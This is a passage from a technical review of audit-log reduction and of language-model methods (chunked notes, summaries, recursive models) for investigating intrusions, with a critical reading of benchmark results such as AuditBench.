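These proofs cover traces, but investigators ask other questions too. Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, object that the designers of earlier methods had checked the usefulness of their reduced logs only in case studies, where an analyst either reached a chosen goal or did not. They proposed three measures that give a percentage instead. Each can be written as

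|R ∩ K| / |R|,

where K is the set of events that the reduction keeps and R is the set that counts as relevant. The measures differ in R, and each goes with an assumption about the intruder:

- Lossless: R contains every event in the log. This suits an intruder who might send signals through the timing of ordinary operations, so that any dropped event could have been evidence.
- Causality-preserving: R contains only events that record a new flow of information, defined much as in causality-preserved reduction. It assumes that the intruder's processes communicate only through ordinary channels such as files and network connections.
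- Attack-preserving: R contains only the new flows that belong to the attack and do not also occur in normal activity. It assumes that the intruder's actions differ from normal behavior.

The attack-preserving measure is close to stage recall, except that it excludes repeated events and any event that also occurs in normal use.

In the five-event example, causality-preserved reduction keeps four events, so it scores 80 percent on the lossless measure and 100 percent on the causality-preserving one. Full dependence preservation keeps two events and scores 40 and 50 percent on those measures, even though a backward trace from the archive still finds the process and the credential file. A low score therefore doesn't contradict the proof by Hossain and colleagues. It means the archive lacks events that could matter to some question other than the trace.

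Michael and colleagues reimplemented the two dependence-preserving methods, causality-preserved reduction and an older method called garbage collection. Garbage collection removes events about things that no longer exist and had no lasting effect, such as a temporary file that one process created and deleted. They also built LogApprox, which learns patterns in the names of the files that each program uses. Firefox, for example, reads many temporary files whose names differ only in long identifiers. LogApprox replaces the identifiers with wildcards, treats the matching files as one, and merges events as causality-preserved reduction does. To prevent overly broad patterns, it groups files only if their paths differ in at most one directory and their names are at least 70 percent similar.

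LogApprox generalizes much as templates do when they mask variable values, but only over file names. Michael and colleagues consider generalizing over network addresses much more dangerous, because even a connection to a common address may be part of an intruder's move to another machine.

To measure how much evidence the reduced logs kept, the researchers used logs of six attacks on programs such as a web browser, a file server and the administration tool Webmin. They ran some of the attacks themselves and obtained logs of the others. Two of the researchers marked the events that a forward trace from the point of entry would reach. The team measured the size reduction separately on Theia, a longer recording from an attack exercise organized by the US defense research agency DARPA.

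| Method | Log removed (Theia) | Causality-preserving score | Attack-preserving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causality-preserved reduction | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Garbage collection | 38% | At least 91% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | 65% | At least 90% in four attacks, 36% in the worst | 100% |
| Full and source dependence preservation | 85% and 91% | 45–80% in three attacks, 6–17% in the two worst | 42–80% in three attacks, 7–17% in the two worst |

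The causality-preserving method has a perfect score in the first row because Michael and colleagues based that measure on the method. The dependence-preserving methods removed the most data, but in the two worst cases they also removed more than four fifths of the events that distinguished the attack from normal activity. An investigator might still have found those attacks. Michael and colleagues note that Hossain's group had identified an attack in another of the DARPA recordings after compressing it with full dependence preservation.

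On the causality-preserving measure, LogApprox and the dependence-preserving methods lost evidence roughly in proportion to the data they removed. On the attack-preserving measure, however, LogApprox matched the score of causality-preserved reduction while removing more data. The amount it removed varied, and on the log of the Webmin attack it reduced the number of events by only 15 percent, from 13,026 to 11,013.

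LogApprox's perfect score also depends on what the measure excludes. Suppose a backup program reads the credential file every night, and an intruder uses the same program to read it. The measure may count the intruder's read as normal activity, and a method could then drop it without lowering its score. All six test attacks exploited programs and ran the attacker's commands through them, so none involved an intruder logging in with a stolen password. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their set of attacks was limited and that their versions of the other methods may differ from the originals.

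A method with low scores can still be the better choice when storage is limited. At the measured reduction rates, a disk that holds 30 days of raw logs would hold about 39 days with causality-preserved reduction and about 336 days with source dependence preservation. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that sophisticated intruders in 2014 remained undetected for an average of 188 days. After that long, the disk with 39 days of detailed logs would have nothing from the start of the intrusion, while the sparser log might still show how the intruder got in. A context window involves a similar choice between detailed logs from a short period and sparse logs from a long one.

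In *FAuST*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, Inam, Goyal and colleagues (2022) studied which reduction methods work well together. In *When is logging sufficient?*, Olegård and Axelsson (2024) examined what a log must contain to be useful after an attack. A 2025 article with the same title counts the studies by Hossain's and Michael's groups among the many that filter existing logs. No measure of validity can reveal that the machine failed to record evidence, since each uses the original log as its standard.

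### Lossless for which question?

Like the count of failed logins discussed earlier, these methods are lossless only for a stated question. Causality-preserved reduction keeps everything needed to determine whether data from the credential file could have reached the archive. But the merged log may look the same whether the process read the file twice or two thousand times. LogApprox can lose the number of files a process opened. It may leave a single entry whether the process opened three files with similar names or three thousand, although opening three thousand looks much more like mass copying.

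Timing can disappear in the same way. Malicious software often contacts its controller at regular intervals, and this regularity can reveal it. Hossain and colleagues' software treats everything received from one address and port within about ten minutes as coming from one source, so it can merge contacts that occur every minute. The merged entry still shows which process communicated with which address. To preserve the pattern, software would have to store the number of contacts and the intervals between them alongside the merged entry. Michael and colleagues suggest that future work explore methods that preserve the timing of repeated events.

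Free-text summaries written by language models don't guarantee a correct answer to any question about the log. If a graph compressed with full dependence preservation has no path from the unfamiliar address to the credential file, the original log had none either. If a summary mentions no connection between them, the model may have left one out. An analyst can ask the model for every process that touched the credential file, but nothing ensures that the list is complete. An evaluator could score a summary with the formula above by marking which relevant events it includes, but the score would apply only to that summary. The proofs by Hossain and colleagues hold for any accurate log, though an intruder may be able to tamper with the log.

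Compression with guarantees cannot replace summaries on its own, because it leaves too much to read. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, full dependence preservation reduced a two-week recording from one Linux desktop from 72.6 million events to about 4.7 million. At 100 tokens per event, the remainder would still fill about 470 context windows of one million tokens each. Later benchmarks give language models logs in graph form, and software can compress a log this way before shortening it further, but the further steps usually have no comparable guarantee.

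US military security requirements address this problem by separating summaries from records, in line with Kent and Souppaya's advice to keep the original files. STIG Viewer's *Virtual Machine Manager Security Requirements Guide* (2025) defines audit reduction as organizing log information into "a summary format that is more meaningful to analysts". An archived operating system requirement, STIG View's *The operating system must not alter original content or time ordering*, prohibits changing the records during this process because altered records could no longer be used for forensic analysis.

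## Experiments with chunked and summarized text

Unlike some compressed provenance graphs, the notes and summaries that language models write come with no proof of what they preserve, so researchers have to measure what these lose. The most controlled experiments use long documents such as novels, court files and company reports. They keep the text and questions fixed and vary whether the model reads the text whole, in chunks, through a rolling summary, or by searching it. Several also change the model, which makes it harder to attribute differences in results to how the text was read.

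### Structured notes on each chunk

*LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways splitting a text leads to wrong answers. In an inter-chunk dependency, evidence in one chunk makes sense only together with evidence in another, like the badge record and the login location in the earlier example. In an inter-chunk conflict, different chunks support contradictory answers. The paper's system, also called LLM×MapReduce, addresses both problems through prompts, without further training.

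In the map step, the model receives one chunk and the user's question, and writes a note with four parts:

- Extracted information: the facts in the chunk that are relevant to the question.
- Rationale: how the model gets from those facts to an answer.
- Answer: a provisional answer, or "NO INFORMATION" if the chunk contains nothing relevant. Later steps ignore notes with this answer.
- Confidence: a score out of 5.

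If the notes don't all fit in the context window, a collapse step divides them into groups that do, and the model merges each group into one note with the same four parts. The software repeats this until all the notes fit. In the reduce step, the model reads the remaining notes and writes the final answer.

The extracted information and the rationale are meant to help with dependencies between chunks by giving the reduce step facts to combine. The confidence scores are meant to help with conflicts, but scores from separate calls are comparable only if every call applies the same standard. Zhou and colleagues therefore include a scored example in the prompt. The example text says that Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that Jerry can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0. The researchers call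 this calibration, though it consists only of instructions and examples.

InfiniteBench is a set of tasks with inputs that average more than 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B, which has a window of only 8,000 tokens, averaged 68.66 on these tasks with the system, compared with 57.34 for GPT-4 reading the text directly. Qwen2-72B gives a fairer test of splitting because it did the tasks both with the system and by reading the text directly.

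| Task (Qwen2-72B) | Text in one call | LLM×MapReduce |
|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden passkey or number (two tasks) | 100 | 100 |
| Find one value among many key-value pairs | 29.00 | 98.80 |
| Questions about a dialogue | 23.00 | 46.50 |
| Find a bug in code | 45.43 | 54.82 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 81.66 | 83.84 |
| Open questions | 21.97 | 23.13 |
| Summarize the text | 31.85 | 32.39 |
| Find a particular number in a list | 59.71 | 54.29 |
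| Average of all nine tasks | 54.74 | 65.97 |

Almost 70 percent of the gain in the average comes from the key-value task, in which the entries look alike and the question names the exact key. The summarization score hardly changed. These results support splitting text to find a known item among many similar ones, but give much less support for splitting it to produce a good overview.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with Llama 3 after removing parts of it. Without calibration, the average on the language tasks fell from 41.23 to 39.18. Without calibration or structured notes, it fell to 25.93, and the score for finding a number in a list fell from 91.43 to 56.00. The average on the retrieval tasks stayed at 97.14. Isolated facts apparently survive in almost any kind of note, while answers that combine information from several chunks depend heavily on the note's format. No test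 removed the structured notes while keeping the calibration, so it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from the format alone.

### Merging notes in a tree

LLM×MapReduce groups notes by whether they fit in the context window, while ToM, short for tree-oriented MapReduce, groups them by meaning. In *ToM*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind *Lost in Decomposition*, use a small model to turn each chunk into a tree of headings and subheadings, with summaries and the original text attached. Software then clusters top headings with similar meanings and has the main model summarize each cluster, repeating this until a few summaries cover everything. The main model then works up from the bottom of the tree, writing notes with much the same four parts as before and resolving conflicts between neighboring notes before passing them to the next level.

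Clustering by meaning groups distant passages on the same subject before the final merge. It would help less with an intrusion whose steps have different subjects. The 03:12 login and the 11:40 credential read have little in common except the intruder, so clustering could easily separate them.

On 100 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 184,000 tokens, GPT-4o answered 45 percent correctly when given the document in one call. It reached 65 percent with five chunks retrieved by search, 72 percent with an earlier chunking system called LongAgent, and 85 percent with ToM. In the one-call test, excess text was dropped from documents that exceeded the context window, so the 45 percent reflects missing text as well as any confusion. ToM's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent without the upper levels of the tree and to 78 percent without confidence scores. The table reporting these two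 drops names DeepSeek-V3 as the model, but most of its scores for the full system match those of GPT-4o.

Before building the tree, ToM also runs a search to select the chunks most relevant to the question. A text of 184,000 tokens makes about 46 chunks of 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose steadily as the number of chunks selected increased from three to seven. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may omit information needed for questions with several steps of reasoning. ToM's results are therefore evidence about choosing and organizing text for a known question, and they don't show that a tree of summaries preserves a whole document.

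### What summaries leave out

Summaries written without a specific question are closer to a daily log report, which software produces before anyone starts investigating. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tested such summaries on 151 US court cases and 194 books, averaging about 156,000 and 133,000 tokens respectively. In hierarchical merging, a model summarizes each chunk of 8,000 tokens, then joins neighboring summaries and summarizes them again until one remains. Ou and Lapata broke the final summaries into single facts and compared them with summaries by human experts. Their score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's facts that the expert summary supports and the share of the expert's facts that the model's summary includes.

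| Method (Llama 3.1 70B) | Court cases | Books |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the text cut to fit the window | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| Hierarchical merging | 48.2 | 42.2 |
| Merging extracted source sentences only | 42.7 | 23.5 |
| Merging summaries with source sentences added | 49.7 | 45.6 |

Splitting the text improved the summaries, though even the best scores are far from a complete and accurate account of what the experts thought important. Summaries built only from source sentences did badly. Source sentences take up more room than a summary of the same event, and the summaries built from them tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions. Source sentences did help when they were added to support existing summaries. In a manual check of one book, 72.7 percent of the claims were correct with added sentences and 59.1 percent without, and the share that contradicted the book fell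 from 27.3 to 18.2 percent. One book is weak evidence, but the automatic scores were also better with added sentences.

This suggests passing the key raw log lines up through every merge along with the notes, which should help prevent errors like a wrong account name. It may do little to prevent omissions, because Ou and Lapata trained the program that extracts sentences to imitate a model's chunk summaries, so it would tend to miss the facts those summaries omit. They also scored only the final text, so their results don't show whether a missing fact was lost in the first note or in a later merge.

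*Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) measures omissions by checking which questions can still be answered from a summary. GPT-5.2 breaks each passage of about 5,000 tokens into statements, arranged from main points to details, and writes questions about them. Other models write summaries of increasing length, and GPT-4.1 mini answers the questions from each summary. Larger models generally benefited more from extra length. Small models did about as well in summaries of less than 300 words but gained little from a limit above 500. Some longer summaries led to fewer correct answers, possibly because they contained inconsistencies or invented claims. Allowing longer notes on each chunk will therefore not reliably preserve more evidence, especially if a small model writes them.

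Their mathematics also shows how a summary can score well and still omit a decisive event. Suppose a set of statements takes r₁, r₂, …, r_N words to express, ordered from shortest to longest, and each statement answers one question. The fewest words that can answer k of the questions are

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k.

If the statements take 6, 8, 10, 12 and 30 words, the best 36-word summary contains the four short ones. The 30-word statement might describe the 03:12 login, including its account, its address and why the address is odd. The summary would then answer 80 percent of the questions but omit the intrusion. Giving important statements more weight would fix this, but someone first has to know which ones are important. Gong and colleagues give equal weight to all questions at the same level and let the relative weight of the levels depend on the task.

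Rolling summaries did far worse in one comparison. Zhou and colleagues ran Chain-of-Agents, which uses them, with the same Llama 3 model as their own system. Chain-of-Agents averaged 15.97 on InfiniteBench, while their system averaged 68.66. It found the hidden passkey in only 9.32 percent of cases, even though the question told the model to look for it. Because Zhou and colleagues were testing a rival method, a better implementation might have scored higher. But with an 8,000-token window and inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, the model usually had to keep the key through many rewrites of the summary, and the result fits the compounding losses calculated earlier.

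None of these summary scores separates early facts from late ones or rare facts from common ones. The belief that a rolling summary loses the beginning of an intrusion first therefore still rests mostly on the reasoning that early facts are rewritten the most times and so have the most chances to be lost. For single calls, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) reported the best-known position effect, which is that models had trouble using information in the middle of a long text. This is becoming less of a problem for isolated facts, which newer models find reliably in texts of a million tokens.

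### Reading the whole text in one call

When the text fits in a model's context window, reading it all in one call can work better than combining notes made on separate parts. Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *SPD-RAG*, using 102 questions about academic papers and financial reports. Each question came with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of text, and its answer drew on every document supplied. In the one-call version, Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the documents together. In the divided version, a separate agent searched each document and reported its findings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro merged the reports.

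| Type of question | One call | Merged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Find a single fact | 86.6 | 74.2 |
| Compare values across documents | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| Sort evidence from many documents into groups | 67.1 | 57.2 |
| Follow a chain of reasoning | 60.9 | 44.1 |
| All questions | 68.0 | 58.1 |

Dividing the text reduced complete answers most. A single call answered 7 of the 49 grouping questions perfectly, and merged reports answered 2. Of the 11 questions that required chains of reasoning, a single call answered 6 perfectly and merged reports answered 2. But dividing the text cost 62 percent less per question than a single call.

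The experiment overstates the damage from dividing the text alone, because the agents used the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and searched their documents instead of reading them in full. The near tie on comparison questions still indicates that separate notes lose little when whoever writes them knows which details the final answer will need. Akay and colleagues explain that these questions mostly require reading a few comparable numbers from each report, and a coordinating model can tell every agent in advance which numbers to extract.

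How quickly a model loses accuracy in a single call as the input grows depends on how much of the text the answer involves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested GPT-5 on inputs from about 8,000 to a million tokens, although its window holds only 272,000. GPT-5 held up well at finding one phrase in unrelated text, which requires only one passage however long the text is. Its accuracy fell much sooner on OOLONG, a benchmark in which the model must classify nearly every entry and combine the results. It fell fastest on OOLONG-Pairs, a variant that involves nearly every pair of entries, where GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 with 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of its window. Newer models may stay accurate on longer inputs, but a large window does not guarantee that a model can relate everything inside it.

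To reconstruct an intrusion, an investigator has to link pairs of events, such as a login and what the account did later. The 100,000 filtered lines in the running example form about 5 billion pairs. Only 1 percent of those pairs have both lines in the same 1,000-line chunk.

Removing irrelevant text helps some models and hurts others. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, selecting chunks from texts of about 9,000 tokens raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 23.99 to 35.14 but lowered GPT-4o's from 55.21 to 53.73. On texts averaging 184,000 tokens, selection helped both models, though part of this gain may come from avoiding truncation. A pre-filter is therefore more likely to help with a weaker model or a very long log, provided it keeps the evidence.

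### Searching and splitting with code

A recursive language model keeps the text outside the context window, in a variable in a Python programming environment. The software gives the model little more than the text's length and instructions for accessing it. The model writes code to inspect, search or split the text, and this code can call another model on any piece, or loop over thousands of pieces and call a model on each. The main model receives only short extracts of the output, then either writes more code or returns an answer.

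Zhang and colleagues compared this with a single call and with an agent that summarizes its accumulated text whenever the window fills. The table gives their results for GPT-5.

| Task | Tokens | One call | Repeated summaries | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |
| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
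| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 70.5 | 91.3 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the recursive model because, to save money, Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5 nano to write the repeated summaries, while the recursive model's code called GPT-5 mini. They mention no such substitution for Qwen3-Coder, with which repeated summarization scored 38.0 on the 1,000-document task and the recursive model scored 44.7. The gap remained large on OOLONG-Pairs, where the scores were 0.3 and 23.1.

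Access to the original text explains much of the advantage on the document task. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 on that task with GPT-5 when it could search the documents in a file, but only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs. Calls to a model from within the code matter most when nearly every entry needs interpretation. Without them, the recursive version of GPT-5 scored 36.0 on OOLONG, lower than GPT-5 scored by reading the text directly, and Zhang and colleagues saw a model fall back on keyword rules.

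Two later papers tested variations of the method. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026), a main agent writes a script that launches further agents, each with its own file and code tools. On 199 OOLONG questions with up to 4 million tokens of text, GPT-5 scored 81.36 percent this way, compared with 71.75 percent for the coding agent Codex using the same model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the original experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One layer of calls improved results on complex tasks but did worse than a plain call on simple retrieval, and a second layer made results much worse. Zhang and colleagues had found that extra layers raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs to 76.0, while a second layer lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48.0 to 26.0. They attribute the drop to frequent syntax errors in Qwen's code, which spread to the calls below.

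Costs are also hard to predict. The recursive version of GPT-5 averaged $0.43 per OOLONG question, compared with $0.14 for a single call, and a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

### From documents to security logs

These tests differ from an investigation most in the question asked. LLM×MapReduce could safely discard chunks marked "NO INFORMATION" because the question determined what was relevant. A model asked whether anything suspicious happened might mark the credential read in chunk 49 as irrelevant, since the account's odd login is in chunk 14. The same note format should work much better if the question is what the backup account did that day. Confidence scores also transfer poorly to investigations. By the scoring in the example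 with Jerry, "the backup account logged in" would get 5 points as a plain fact, while "someone has stolen its password" would get a middling score as an inference. A merge that favors high scores could then remove the suspicion and keep the routine description.

Many of the tests also guarantee that there is something to find. Every document matters in the tests Akay and colleagues used, and the 1,000-document task always includes the evidence. Investigators have no such guarantee, since most days contain no intrusion. A method that is good at finding an existing answer may still raise false alarms on ordinary logs, which these scores don't measure.

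Log summaries are also far more compressed. The expert summaries that Ou and Lapata used as references were a little over 100 times shorter than their sources. In the running example, a chunk's note is more than 300 times shorter than the chunk, and the final summary is 10,000 times shorter than the filtered log. Books and court documents also have headings, repetition and emphasis that show which points matter. Logs have severity labels at best, and a successful login with a stolen password is normally labeled low severity.

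Repetition in logs could make evidence of an intrusion easier or harder to find. Qwen2-72B easily found the hidden passkey, which differs from the text around it, in one call, but it struggled to find a value among similar key-value pairs until the system split the text. By analogy, the 03:20 scheduled task might stand out in a chunk full of logins, and smaller chunks should make it easier to notice. The 03:12 login resembles thousands of others, and the investigator has no exact key to look up. A system like ToM might place it in a cluster of successful logins and summarize the cluster as normal activity.

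Code can avoid this averaging when it can compute the unusual feature. A short program could search a month of logins and list every address that is new for its account, which would catch the 03:12 event without a model reading the lines. But the model has to produce that check without being told what to look for, and the experiments on documents rarely test this, because their questions already include that information.

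## Benchmarks on chunked and re-encoded security logs

The most direct test of chunking on security logs comes from Anand and colleagues. Their benchmark, AuditBench, contains 51 scenarios, each a short recording of an attack or of ordinary activity. They made 25 of the recordings on virtual machines and cut the other 26 from OpTC, a large public collection of logs from DARPA that includes documented attacks. The benchmark has four tasks:

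- Classification: decide whether an alert refers to a real attack.
- Persistence: find the steps that let an intruder keep access, such as creating a scheduled task.
- Lateral movement: find outgoing connections that could give an intruder control of another machine.
- Exfiltration: find the theft of users' data.

The tests covered two large models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three smaller ones, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. All five date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The software splits each recording into chunks of 1,000 raw lines or 400 lines in graph form, which are about the same number of tokens. The model rates each finding as low, medium or high suspicion, and the software pools the findings from all chunks and counts only those rated high as detections. In the three investigation tasks, a detection must also match known details of the attack, such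 as the time of a connection and the machine it reached.

When the logs are converted to graph form, each line is an edge of the provenance graph. This conversion shrank some of the laboratory recordings much more than others.

| Recording | Raw lines | Edges | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement by hijacking a remote session (Windows) | 1,782,760 | 3,189 | 559 |
| Exfiltration to a USB drive (Windows) | 722,782 | 3,917 | 185 |
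| Exfiltration to cloud storage (Linux) | 15,490 | 3,801 | 4 |
| Persistence through a hidden remote connection (Linux) | 642 | 304 | 2 |

Even the largest reductions, which produced graphs hundreds of times shorter than the raw logs, left enough evidence to find the attacks. In each task, at least one model found all five laboratory attacks from logs in edge form at some chunk size. On classification, Llama 4 Maverick did so without flagging any chunk of ordinary activity. Anand and colleagues do not report how many of the relevant events remained after the conversion.

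### Chunk size

The two Gemini models have context windows of a million tokens, so Anand and colleagues could also test them on larger chunks. The table shows how many of the five laboratory attacks each model found when the logs were in edge form, with false positives in parentheses.

| Task and model | 200 edges | 400 edges | 800 edges | 1,600 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, Flash | 5 (3) | 4 (4) | 3 (5) | 3 (5) |
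| Persistence, Pro | 5 (10) | 4 (8) | 5 (8) | 5 (5) |
| Exfiltration, Flash | 2 (10) | 5 (8) | 3 (10) | 3 (8) |
| Exfiltration, Pro | 2 (19) | 5 (15) | 2 (14) | 2 (4) |
| Lateral movement, Flash | 4 (25) | 5 (11) | 5 (8) | 5 (6) |
| Lateral movement, Pro | 4 (17) | 5 (12) | 5 (6) | 5 (2) |

Anand and colleagues describe performance as "fairly stable" across chunk sizes and say that the smallest chunks occasionally omit necessary context. But a drop from five detected exfiltrations to two would be serious if it were real, and five attacks are too few to tell whether it is. Detecting five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48 percent, and detecting three out of five with any rate from 15 to 95 percent.

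Comparing the columns attack by attack doesn't help much, even though every column uses the same five attacks. When Pro went from finding five exfiltrations to finding two, three attacks changed from found to missed. If chunk size made no difference and changes were equally likely in either direction, three changes would all go the same way one time in four. Even if all five attacks changed, they would all go the same way one time in 16, which is above the usual cutoff of one in 20. The table therefore cannot show that performance is stable or that any chunk size is better at finding attacks.

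Some recordings were so short that changing the chunk size did not change what the model read. In a similar test on raw logs, with chunks of 500 to 4,000 lines, the only lateral movement attack was in a recording of 193 lines. Flash read all 193 lines in one call at every chunk size, but it found the attack at 500, 2,000 and 4,000 lines and missed it at 1,000. All five persistence recordings had fewer than 2,000 raw lines, yet Pro found all five attacks with chunks of 2,000 lines and only four with chunks of 4,000. Results on identical text therefore differed by one attack, even though the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible.

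The longest of these five recordings has 437 edges, and it was the only one divided differently when the chunk size rose from 400 to 800 edges. With that change, Flash found one attack fewer and Pro found one more. This makes the decline in Flash's persistence scores, from 5 to 4 to 3, much less convincing as evidence that longer chunks make the model miss attacks.

The exfiltration results are harder to dismiss. Both models did best with the default chunks of 400 edges. On raw logs, both found all four attacks at the default of 1,000 lines and only two at every other size. Better results at a middle size would fit the trade-off described earlier, in which small chunks separate related events and large ones confuse the model. However, the four sets of results are not independent, because they come from two closely related models and largely the same attacks. The researchers had also refined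 the prompts using errors on some of the laboratory recordings, which may have favored the default size.

Chunk size had a clearer effect on false positives in the lateral movement task. As chunks grew from 200 to 1,600 edges, false positives fell from 25 to 6 for Flash and from 17 to 2 for Pro, probably because larger chunks require fewer calls and each call gives the model another chance to report something. In the classification task, larger chunks produced fewer false alarms, but Flash flagged a larger share of the ordinary activity, rising from 26 of 39 chunks at 200 edges to all 7 at 1,600. Flash also flagged all five attacks at every size, but a model that flags nearly everything would do so even if it couldn't recognize an attack.

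### Raw logs and graph edges

AuditBench also compares results on edges and raw logs from the same recordings. It excludes OpTC, which has no raw logs, and the Windows recordings, whose raw logs are too long. That leaves 8 scenarios for classification, 6 for lateral movement, 10 for persistence and 9 for exfiltration. Each count includes the same five recordings of ordinary activity, so the numbers of attacks are much smaller. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score on edges, then on raw logs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of detections that are correct and the share of attacks found.

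| Model | Classification (3 attacks) | Lateral movement (1 attack) | Persistence (5 attacks) | Exfiltration (4 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
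| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.57 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that edges are strictly better for Llama 4 Maverick and that raw logs are better for Gemini 2.5 Pro on every task, although Pro's scores on lateral movement are tied. Llama's advantage with edges is only one more attack found in each of three tasks and one fewer false positive in exfiltration. Since results on identical text can differ by one attack, this is weak evidence that edges suit Llama better. The evidence that raw logs suit Pro better is somewhat stronger and comes mostly from false positives. On persistence, Pro found all five attacks with no false positives in the raw logs, and four attacks with eight false positives in the edges.

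The difference between the two formats was largest for GPT-5 mini. On classification, it found all three attacks in the raw logs and none in edge form, with no false positives in either. Llama found all three in edge form, so the conversion had not removed the evidence. In the terms of the theory of usable information, the evidence was there but GPT-5 mini could not use it. A company that converts its logs to a graph therefore has to test the conversion with the model it will use.

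The two forms also led to different mistakes. Of the 75 false positives on recordings available in both forms, only one occurred in both. Keeping only the detections that occur in both forms would remove almost all of these false positives, but Anand and colleagues do not report how many true detections would remain.

The wording of the prompt often mattered more than the form of the log. Describing each kind of attack more specifically in the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score for persistence in edge form from 0.12 to 0.58, and for exfiltration from 0.12 to 0.62. Most of the improvement came from fewer false positives. The prompt specifies what to keep from each chunk, so two systems with identical chunks but different prompts can produce very different notes.

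### Attacks the models missed

Some of the attacks counted as missed did appear in the models' output. Four of the five models scored zero on the one lateral movement attack in raw logs, but all four reported it with medium suspicion. Counting medium ratings as detections also raised Llama's persistence detections in raw logs from one to four out of five, and GPT-5's from two to four. These are losses of emphasis like the one in the running example, where a note describes the intruder's upload as a probable backup.

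However, lowering the threshold worsened the results for most models. With logs in edge form, Llama flagged another 66 percent of the chunks of ordinary activity, and GPT-5 another 28 percent. The main exception was GPT-5 on raw logs, which scored better on nearly every task. AuditBench does not test a reduce step that reads the medium findings from all chunks together. Such a step might find that some of them support each other.

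The OpTC recordings were harder, especially for lateral movement. Five recordings of 20 seconds each contained 19 instances in total.

| Model | Instances found (of 19) | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 15 |

The intruders in several of these recordings used Windows Management Instrumentation, a standard tool for managing Windows machines remotely, so their connections may have looked like an administrator's work. If medium ratings had counted, GPT-5 would have found 9 of the 24 instances across the laboratory and OpTC recordings instead of 2. The Gemini models would have found no more, so they either rated the missed connections low or did not mention them. The recordings fill one to six chunks each, so extreme length cannot explain the low recall. In contrast, all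 five models found both OpTC exfiltrations.

Anand and colleagues did not analyze the missed attacks because, they explain, a model that finds nothing harmful usually leaves no output to study. The results therefore don't show whether a chunk boundary separated the events needed to recognize an attack, or the model received them all in one chunk and still failed to flag them. An evaluator could find out by marking those events, checking which ones shared a chunk, and rerunning the missed cases with the events together.

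On OpTC, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each wrongly flagged 12 of 145 chunks of ordinary activity, or 8 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. At 8 percent, the 100 daily chunks in the running example would produce about eight false reports a day, compared with the five assumed earlier. At least four models shared each of 19 false positives, and the explanations for 18 of these relied heavily on names. For example, two models treated a harmless scheduled task as suspicious because it was called "clear_logs". If the models depend this much on names, they might miss the 03:20 task just because it has an ordinary one.

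AuditBench is also easier than a real investigation. Every scenario assumes that an alert or another pointer has already led the analyst to the right part of the log. The researchers cut the OpTC attack recordings around known attack events, so in effect the pre-filter made no mistakes. The recordings last between 4 seconds and 36 minutes, while the intrusion in the running example takes more than 19 hours. Anand and colleagues left out alerts whose evidence spans very long periods because of the cost, and did not test intruders who deliberately try to evade language models. Their pooling also avoids the losses of a summarizing reduce step, so the results measure how well models read individual chunks once someone else has found the right ones.

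### Grouping events and expanding from suspicious ones

A system called SHIELD goes further and selects the relevant part of the log itself. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Alerts to Intelligence*, designed it to reduce logs of millions of events to a few hundred before a language model carries out the main investigation. It works as follows:

1. Software keeps only events on running commands and on application activity, and only certain fields of each event: the event type, the time, the command line, identifiers for the objects involved, and any network addresses and file paths.
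2. A small model trained on attack-free logs scores how unusual each event is. The software divides the log into half-hour windows, scores each window by the average of its most unusual 10 percent of events, and keeps at most three windows.
3. If too many events remain, the software groups those that are identical except for their times. Each group keeps its first time, last time and count.
4. A language model picks out the most suspicious command lines.
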